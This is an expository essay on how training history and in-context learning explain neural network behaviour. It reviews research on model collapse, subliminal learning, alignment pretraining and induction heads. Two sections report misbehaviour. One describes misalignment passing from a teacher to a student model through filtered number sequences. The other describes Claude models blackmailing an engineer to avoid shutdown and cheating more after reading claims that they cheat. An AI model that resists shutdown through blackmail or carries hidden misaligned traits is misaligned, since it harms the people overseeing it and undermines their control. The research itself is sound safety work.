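Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes still applies. Suppose the Llama model that learned from worked examples abandons a failing line of calculation in a Countdown puzzle. Its weights and the calculation so far explain how it comes to backtrack at that point. To explain why it has weights that make it backtrack, we need the worked examples and the many rounds of training in which attempts with backtracking received more reward.

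## Training on data that earlier models produced or changed

In on-policy training, a network's outputs affect its own next update. Outputs can also affect later models, though more slowly. People post text that a chatbot wrote, and developers later collect it to train a new model. Developers also deliberately use existing models to generate training data. A new model that starts from random weights can therefore still get part of its behaviour from earlier models.

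The nearest parallel in biology is ecological inheritance, as when earthworms live in soil that earlier worms have altered. The parallel fails in two ways. First, training makes a model more likely to produce text like the text it learned from, so model-written text can pass on traits directly, as genes do. Altered soil affects which worms do well, but it doesn't make them resemble the soil. Second, developers can keep a copy of the old data, while worms can't go back to the soil their ancestors started with.

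### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied successive generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before. They call the decline that follows **model collapse**. At first the models lose information about rare events. Later their output may vary much less than the original data and bear little resemblance to it.

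A bell curve is enough to show the effect. Fit a normal distribution to *M* data points, draw *M* new points from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the points' average squared distance from their own mean. Points lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*M*. After *n* generations,

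expected variance = (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ × original variance

With 100 points per generation, each step keeps 99 per cent of the variance on average, so about 37 per cent is left after 100 generations.

Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Both can be true because a few lines of models with very large variance maintain the average while almost all the others lose nearly all their variance. For example, if each generation multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, the average factor would be 1, but one step of each kind would leave only 0.75 of the original variance.

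Rare events disappear in a similar way. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 samples. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. Eventually only one outcome remains, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. Biologists use the same mathematics for genetic drift. Selection didn't remove the lost outcomes, just as it didn't favour pale feet on the island.

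Sampling is only one source of error. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and its training method may favour some solutions over others. A bias too small to notice in one model can build up over many generations.

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained a model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text. The model wrote a continuation for every passage in the training set, and these continuations became the next model's training data. Over the generations, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 9 model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

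When each generation was also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance fell only slightly, although those models trained for twice as many passes. The experiment does not isolate sampling error, because the text-generation method searched for likely continuations and so left out unusual ones from the start.

The way one model turns passages into text is a proximate cause of its output and, when the next model is trained on that output, an ultimate cause of the next model's mechanism.

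### Replacing data and accumulating it

In those experiments, new data replaced most or all of the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to all the earlier data. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the original data came from earlier models. The loss on held-out stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when stories accumulated. Models trained on equally large datasets with none of the original stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger datasets explain only part of the difference.

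Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, where each generation adds fresh noise to the data. If data are replaced, the noise from every generation adds up and the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first model's error. If data accumulate, the noise from generation *i* affects only a fraction 1/*i* of the dataset. Its contribution to the squared error is then 1/*i*², and the total is

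1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the first model's error. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The same formulas show what would have happened if all the accumulated data had been real:

| Generation | Data replaced | Data accumulated | Same amount of data, all real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | Less than 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | Less than 0.01 |

The last two columns help to explain why papers appear to contradict each other on whether collapse is avoided. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and model-written data unless the model-written share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that a share of only 0.1 per cent can stop a model improving as its dataset grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays below some limit. The middle column meets that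 standard, even though it shows no improvement from a hundredfold increase in data.

The two sides also disagree about how soon these effects would matter. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates how long total collapse takes in the simple model where outcomes vanish one by one. The expected number of generations is proportional to the number of samples per generation, so with a billion samples per generation, total collapse would take billions of generations. The paper concludes that, taken at face value, this model implies "virtually no present threat" of total collapse. But rare outcomes can disappear much earlier.

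Adding generated data to earlier data, rather than replacing it, does not fully protect rare cases. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of faces that accumulated in this way, the error still rose slowly, and the later models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) accepts that accumulation prevents complete collapse, and tries to forecast when a model's coverage of rare cases will fall below a set level. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little available text could be affected first.

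### Predictions that change what they predict

A model can also change later data without producing any of it. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and fill it. Perdomo and colleagues called this **performative prediction** in a 2020 paper of the same name. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on new data, which the previous version has influenced.

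Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose people watch a certain video for 1 minute if the prediction is zero, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of real viewing. If θ is the prediction, the outcome is

1 + 0.5θ

If the model first predicts 0, the outcome is 1. When it is retrained to predict 1, the outcome is 1.5, then 1.75 after the next retraining, and the predictions approach 2. At 2 the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing, which makes it a **stable point**. This value depends on both the video's appeal and the predictions' influence on viewing. Without that influence, the model would have settled on 1.

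More generally, if the outcome is α + βθ, retraining approaches α/(1 − β) as long as β is between −1 and 1. The navigation app has a negative β. With α = 1 and β = −0.5, the predictions go 1, 0.5, 0.75 and approach two-thirds. With the same α and β = 1.5, they go 1, 2.5, 4.75 and grow without limit.

Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions, which researchers usually add to help a model generalize, can also make predictions settle even when feedback is strong. In the last case, a suitable penalty divides each new prediction by 4, and the predictions settle at 0.4. This is the wrong number of minutes, but a video with twice the underlying appeal would settle at 0.8, so the model still ranks the two correctly.

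When retraining converges, the starting point doesn't help explain the final model. A model that began by predicting 10 would next predict 6, then 4, then 3, and also end up near 2. To explain why the final model predicts 2 rather than 1, we need to know that its predictions influenced viewers, but not what the first version predicted. Hardt extends this analysis to language models that repeatedly train on a mixture of real and model-written text, and works out when the first model's influence disappears.

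Soil stays altered after the earthworms that worked it have died, but in this simple version the model's effect doesn't last. If the platform stopped using predictions, viewing would return to 1 minute at once. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the response depend on the population's current state as well as on the model. For example, if half of people's viewing time carried over from the previous round as habit, it would fall from 2 minutes to 1.5, then 1.25, and gradually approach 1. Later models would then be trained on behavior that a discarded model had changed.

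### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and punctuation, and trained a student on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but after training it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Cloud and colleagues call this **subliminal learning**.

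More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which made it misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers would not want. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the sequences it produced. A student trained on the filtered sequences gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. Some of its answers called for crime and violence.

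Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and one small training step moves the teacher's weights by *d*. In a linear model, imitating the teacher's output on an input *x* moves the student by a positive multiple of (*d* · *x*)*x*. The overlap between the two movements is then a positive multiple of

(*d* · *x*)²

which cannot be negative, whatever *x* is. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks in general.

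A model with two weights shows why the shared start matters. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the trait is a positive response to the input (1, 1). Training moves the teacher's weights from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), so its response to (1, 1) rises from 0 to 0.2. The student imitates the teacher only on the input (1, 0), where the teacher outputs 0.1.

| Student's starting weights | Weights after imitation | Response to (1, 1) before | Response to (1, 1) after |
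|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (0.1, −0.5) | 0 | −0.4 |

The first student acquires half the trait without seeing the input that reveals it. The second matches the teacher equally well on (1, 0) but moves away from the trait.

In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, number sequences passed preferences only between models with the same or closely matched origins. Preferences passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights, but not between other pairs of different models.

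Later work shows that starting the teacher and student from the same model helps transfer but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small Pythia models on numbers generated by one another. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19 per cent of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures.

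Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. In Pythia models, the random numbers produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, which means that much of the signal was in the frequencies. In OLMo models, they produced only 5 to 36 per cent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's weights.

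In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, putting the teacher's numbers in a model's prompt, without training on them, never produced the preference for owls. The numbers influenced the student through its training history but not as current input. Someone who inspected the training data would find nothing about owls, so they would have to find out which model wrote the numbers to explain the preference.

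### Text about AI

The internet contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. If a model learns from them how an AI typically behaves, it might be more likely to behave that way when it plays the part of an AI assistant. Alex Turner raised this possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* and called for experiments.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that training after pretraining matters much more. Chatbots mostly behave like the helpful assistants that companies train them to be, not like robots in films. The essay describes an Anthropic experiment in which documents claiming that Claude often cheats on its tasks made the model cheat more, but even simple further training on its behaviour removed most of the effect.

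Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion weights each. They varied only the text about AI. Other language models wrote the added documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the training data. Each test question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Before any further training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

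| Text about AI | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 per cent occurred on questions that no document covered, so the last model had not simply memorized answers. The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed, because removing text about AI helped, but adding more text about misaligned AI had no effect on the other questions.

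All four models then received the same further training on conversations and preferred answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. These results support AI Futures Project's view that frightening stories do little lasting damage, but not its broader claim that pretraining has only a minor influence. However, the tests were simple choices between two options, and the further training did not include the reinforcement learning that companies now use heavily.

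*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from Anthropic's models. In a fictional scenario, some Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers suspected that safety training did not cover such situations, and that the models therefore relied on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters. In a similar scenario about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

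Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, along with stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's values persisted through reinforcement learning.

Changing the name in the prompt altered a proximate cause, and adding documents altered an ultimate one. Both results fit the researchers' explanation, but neither shows what the model learned from the stories. Many of the stories showed characters handling criticism calmly and setting healthy boundaries. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked equally well.

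## Learning that happens while the network runs

Evolution took thousands of generations to build the warbler's response to day length, which then works within days. Similarly, in the networks described so far, training sets the weights and a forward pass then uses them without changing them. But a language model can also learn a new task from its input. Given the prompt "plum 7, chair 2, pear 7, table", a capable model continues with "2". Its weights may already group plums with pears and chairs with tables, but which number goes with which group is arbitrary, and the model can learn that only from the prompt. Improving at a task from examples in the input, with the weights unchanged, is called **in-context learning**.

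If a network learns while it runs, the history behind its behaviour may be only seconds old. Studying the same forward pass may then help explain both how the network works and how it came to work that way.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two senses in which researchers use the term. Some test models on particular tasks, like the one with the fruit and furniture. Others measure how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. The paper takes the second approach and compares the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. By the 50th token the language and type of document are usually clear, so the difference mostly reflects what the model gains from the text after that.

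### Induction heads

At each position in a text, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions and takes more of the value from positions whose keys match well.

Induction heads are the heads that predict "Mayr" after a second "Ernst". They depend on another head in an earlier layer, and the two work together as follows:

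1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "Mayr" now carries the information that "Ernst" came before it.
2. When "Ernst" appears again, the induction head's query matches positions that follow an "Ernst", so the head attends to "Mayr".
3. The induction head copies "Mayr" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

These steps work for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in training. A list of common word pairs could not cover those random pairs. Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Such a head could solve the furniture example by matching "table" to "chair" and copying the number that followed "chair".

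"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) describes experiments on 34 transformers over the course of training, including more than 50,000 deletions of attention heads. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also gained most of their in-context learning. When a change to the architecture shifted the time at which the heads formed, the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. In small models, deleting the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

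The first head matters only because of what it passes to the second. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer network that reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on a simple labelling task. Removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output, but keeping its input to the second layer, lowered accuracy by 0.01 points.

For large models, the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning is only correlational, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified other heads in the language model GPT-J that contribute to in-context learning on tasks such as naming a country's capital but do not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats the two kinds of head as distinct but correlated mechanisms.

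### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Some tasks require more than copying. Suppose the input contains the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and then asks for the output that goes with 3. One way to answer is to fit a model with a single weight, output = *w* × input, by gradient descent. If *w* starts at 0 and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the slope is

(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10

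With a step size of 0.2, the weight moves to 2, and the answer for 3 is 6.

An attention layer can reach the same answer without computing the weight. Let each example's input be its key and its output be its value, and let the new input, 3, be the query. In a simplified version called linear attention, the layer multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds up the results. (Standard attention first converts the matches into shares that add up to 1.) If the layer's own weights supply the factor of 0.2, it computes

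0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × 30 = 6

Both methods do the same arithmetic in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples and then multiplies the result by 3, while attention multiplies each example by 3 and then combines them.

The general result comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They proved that one layer of linear attention can reproduce one step of gradient descent for inputs and outputs that are lists of numbers. (They average the loss over the examples instead of adding it up, so the step size of 0.2 here corresponds to 0.4 in their version.)

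They then checked whether training finds this solution by training a single linear attention layer on random linear problems, most of them with ten examples each. Its predictions agreed almost perfectly with one step of gradient descent, and both got worse together on inputs larger than any in training. After correcting for scale, they averaged the trained weights with the weights from their proof, and the loss stayed the same. This suggests that training had found the same algorithm, rather than a different one that gave similar answers. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) supports this by proving that one such step is the best a single linear attention layer can do.

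This learning depends on the earlier training, which sets the step size. A step of 0.2 works perfectly for the inputs 1 and 2 because 1² + 2² = 5 and 1/5 = 0.2. If the examples were 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, the same layer would output 12 instead of 6. The layer has only one step size, so training finds a value that works well on average across the training problems. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as learning on two timescales, in which slow changes to the weights prepare the network to adapt quickly to its input.

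In these experiments, each token contained both an input and its output, unlike tokens in ordinary text. When von Oswald and colleagues put the two in separate tokens, a two-layer network apparently used its first layer to combine neighbouring tokens, much as a previous-token head does, and its second layer to perform the gradient step.

### Whether language models do this

Transformers can carry out gradient descent, but this does not show that language models do. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that earlier experiments trained networks only on sets of worked examples, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. The proof that transformers can carry out gradient descent also uses unrealistic weights. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99 per cent of the weights that produce keys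 and queries would have to be zero, but far fewer of the real model's weights are even close to zero.

Shen and colleagues' strongest argument concerns the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the gradients, so the order makes no difference. But when they gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions changed substantially, and more than those of copies trained on the same examples, even with optimizers that can be sensitive to order.

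Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens from a model given examples in its prompt with those from a model trained on the same examples. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the examples in different orders. Training also worked poorly with few examples. In sorting news stories by topic, training on eight examples gave 42 per cent accuracy, and training on 512 gave 69 per cent. In-context learning reached comparable accuracy with far fewer examples.

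These results are good evidence that putting examples in a prompt does not have the same effect as training the whole model on them. They are weaker evidence against the idea that attention fits some smaller model hidden inside the network. Shen and colleagues tested two plausible sets of weights for that smaller model and could not test every set. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

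### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a more general equivalence between adding context and changing the next layer's weights in *Learning without training*. Suppose an attention step outputs 2 for a token on its own and 5 when the token follows some context, and the next layer multiplies this output by a weight of 3. With the context, the result is 15. The network would get the same result without the context if the weight were 7.5, so the context has the same effect as raising the weight by 4.5.

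For lists of numbers, let **a** be the attention output without the context and **δ** the difference that the context makes. The smallest change to the weights *W* that has the same effect is

Δ*W* = (*W***δ**)**a**ᵀ / ‖**a**‖²

Dherin and colleagues extended the formula to several layers and checked it in a ten-layer network. The two ways of computing each layer's output differed by about a millionth.

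The equivalence is exact, but it does not by itself show that the network is learning. As Dherin and colleagues stress, the network never computes the changed weights. The formula also holds for any context, and even for an untrained network with random weights. And the change differs from token to token, whereas ordinary training produces a single set of weights for all inputs. For example, if another token gave an attention output of 1 without the context and 5 with it, the weight would have to rise to 15 instead of 7.5.

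Dherin and colleagues trained a transformer on linear problems and compared the weight changes implied by the examples in its context with the changes from actually training on those examples. The two sets of changes pointed in much the same direction and reduced the error in a similar way. The researchers could also approximate the effect of a context with a single fixed change to the weights. They fitted this change to as many as 100 new inputs, and it then worked well on others.

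### Training data that favour in-context learning

Pretraining rewards a network only for predicting the next token, but in-context learning can develop without anyone aiming for it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data.

Chan and colleagues trained transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one, which the network had to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize the labels. But in some sequences, which they call "bursty", the character in the final image also appeared three times among the labelled ones, so a network could copy the label from there instead.

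To find out which method a network used, the researchers tested it on characters it had never seen and reassigned the labels 0 and 1 for each sequence. Memorized labels were useless, and guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

Networks trained on more bursty sequences did better on this test and worse at recalling memorized labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did increasing it to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. In-context learning required both bursty sequences and many characters. Ordinary text has both properties. For example, an unusual surname is rare overall but likely to reappear once it has appeared in an article, so using the earlier text helps more than memorizing what usually follows that name.

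Language models can also recall memorized facts, so Chan and colleagues looked for data that produced both this ability and in-context learning. They found it in data where an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly how words are distributed in natural languages. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29 per cent of such data, while thousands of others are rare. Networks trained on it memorized the common characters and still learned new ones from context. When the distribution was so uneven that three characters made up 97 per cent of the data, in-context learning disappeared.

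The architecture mattered too. Chan and colleagues gave the same data to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, carrying forward a summary of it. The recurrent networks had as many weights as the transformers but never did better than guessing on the new characters. So an explanation of why training produced in-context learning has to include both the data and the attention mechanism that the finished network uses.

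### An ability that appears and then fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million. In-context learning appeared and then gradually faded, while the training loss kept falling. Copying a label from the context would have worked throughout, because every training sequence was bursty, but the networks came to rely on memorized labels.

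Making the networks deeper did not prevent the decline of in-context learning. Using more characters slowed it, and a moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop it altogether. The effect of the penalty suggests that in-context learning, like the general circuit for modular addition, needs smaller weights than memorizing does. The order was the reverse of grokking, however, because these networks learned the more general method first and then lost it.

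The two-layer network described earlier, in which in-context learning and a later strategy shared the second layer and competed for the first, helped to explain the change. Singh and colleagues (2025) suspected that in-context learning lost because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, while the later strategy matched a drawing to a label that never varied. When they made one of the labelled images identical to the unlabelled one, in-context learning persisted in both the small network and one with 12 layers.

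The researchers arrived at this experiment by working out how both strategies operated, so knowing the mechanism helped them explain its history. The shared second layer had also helped in-context learning appear.

None of these experiments used a large language model. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the many rare words in natural language might delay the decline in these models, which would explain why nobody had reported it.

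### Fit and complexity

A simple trade-off may explain both the appearance and the decline. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences from a limited number of tasks. In one experiment, each task was an urn with a certain mixture of coloured balls, and the network had to predict the next ball from those already drawn. They compared the networks with two ideal methods. The memorizing method assumes the balls come from one of the urns used in training, while the generalizing method allows for any mixture.

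Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and the other with 10 per cent. If 60 of the first 100 balls from a new urn are red, the memorizing method assigns nearly all the probability to the 90 per cent urn, so it gives a probability of about 0.9 that the next ball is red. The generalizing method gives about 0.6. On sequences from the training urns, however, the memorizing method does better because it considers only the two mixtures that can occur.

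Wurgaft and colleagues modelled training as a gradual shift between the two methods. In their model, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − *C*

Here *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much better memorizing fits the training data, and *C* is a penalty for the greater complexity of memorizing. The constants γ and α determine how fast the evidence builds up. The network generalizes early in training, while the penalty is larger than the advantage in fit, and memorizes once that advantage outweighs the penalty.

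For example, if γ = 1, α = 0.5, Δ*L* = 0.1 and *C* = 10, the two methods are equally favoured when *N* is 10,000. Doubling the penalty to 20 raises this value to 40,000. Adding tasks raises the penalty, because there is more to memorize, and eventually also reduces the advantage in fit. If that advantage becomes small enough, the network may keep generalizing however long training lasts.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model's three constants to the outputs of networks from 11 training runs. The model predicted the networks' outputs closely, even for amounts of training and numbers of tasks not used in the fitting. For linear problems, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variation on average. This is impressive for so few constants, although two methods were enough to describe most of what the networks did in these experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues measured each method's complexity by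 compressing a program for it, and they accept that this may not reflect how hard the method is for a transformer to implement.

They explicitly separate why networks learn these strategies from how networks implement them, and their model does not use the weights. One can therefore explain much about why in-context learning appears and fades without knowing about induction heads, and describe induction heads without knowing what training data produced them.

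### Systems that change their weights or memory in use

In all of these experiments the weights stay fixed while the network processes its input, but some newer designs change weights during processing. In a **test-time training** layer, which Yu Sun and colleagues described for language models in 2024, the layer's memory of a text is itself a small model with its own weights. The layer derives two sets of numbers from each token and takes a gradient step that makes this inner model better at predicting one set from the other. Ordinary training determines how the layer derives these numbers and what the inner weights' starting values are. The inner weights are reset to those values for each new text.

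An inner model might have one weight that starts at 0 and is updated after each of the two earlier examples, with a step size of 0.2. The example 1 → 2 moves the weight to 0.4. The example 2 → 4 then leaves an error of 3.2, so the weight rises by 0.2 × 3.2 × 2 = 1.28, to 1.68. For the input 3, the layer outputs 5.04. The earlier calculation gave 6 because it used both examples in a single step. A programmer could stop the network after the second example and find 1.68 in its memory.

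*Nested Learning*, a 2025 paper by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, extends the idea to more than two rates of change. It treats a model and its optimizer as nested learning problems, each with its own update rate, and proposes an architecture whose parts change at different rates. If one part updated after every token, another after every 100 tokens and a third after every 10,000, then over a text of 20,000 tokens the first would update 20,000 times, the second 200 times and the third twice.

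The aim is **continual learning**, in which a system keeps learning after its initial training without losing earlier knowledge. Simply continuing gradient descent on new data often fails because the same weights store old and new abilities. For example, a model with one weight that has learned to map 1 to 2 can learn to map 1 to 5 only by losing the first mapping. Parts of the network that change slowly can protect older knowledge while faster parts adapt.

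In everyday chatbots, software typically provides memory by saving notes about a user or task as text and inserting them into later prompts. The weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version, so what looks like lasting learning is often in-context learning from the saved notes.

### One distinction with several timescales

These systems could be taken to show that Mayr's distinction collapses. In a test-time training layer, a forward pass both uses the weights and changes some of them, so the same computation that produces one answer also produces the mechanism behind the next. Faster training alone would not cause this problem, because training and answering would still be separate processes.

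Alternatively, the distinction survives if each question specifies which state of the mechanism it is about. For the layer that answered 5.04, there are at least three questions:

| Question | Answer | When the cause acted |
|---|---|---|
| How does the layer get 5.04 from the input 3? | It multiplies the input by its inner weight, 1.68 | Now |
| Why is the inner weight 1.68? | The layer took a gradient step on each of two examples | Earlier in the same text |
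| Why does the layer learn from examples in this way? | Its design and its original training gave it that rule and step size | Before anyone used it |

Mayr's example of the gosling already involved three explanations: its present memory, what it saw soon after hatching, and natural selection. Mayr grouped the first two as proximate. For a network, it is clearer to call the examples a proximate cause of the answer when discussing the whole text, and an ultimate cause of the inner weight when explaining that weight. The terms are relative here in the same way as they were for the nested loops.

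The answers in the table also remain independent in the sense the lean distinction requires. As with the one-weight network earlier, a programmer could type in the final weight, 1.68, and the layer would output 5.04 without having received the examples.

Linear attention is a harder case, because a programmer can run it in two ways. The programmer can keep both examples and compare each of them with every new input. A formula from Dherin and colleagues implies that the programmer can also combine the examples once into a stored weight, 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, and then delete them. Both versions give the same answer for every input, such as 6 for an input of 3. In the first version the examples still help produce the answer, while in the second they are past events that left a stored weight behind.

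The boundary between a network's input and its learned mechanism can therefore depend on a programming choice that doesn't affect its answers. The collapse reading is partly right, because a network that learns in use may have no single point where its history ends and its operation begins. But the second reading is better, because in either version we can still identify what is producing the answer now and what put it there.

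The timescale also matters when something goes wrong. If a chatbot keeps giving a user outdated advice, an engineer can delete its saved notes and start a new conversation. If the advice changes, the notes helped cause it, and correcting them may be enough. If the advice stays the same, the engineer has to look for the cause in the weights, the training that produced them, or the instructions that the company adds to every conversation.
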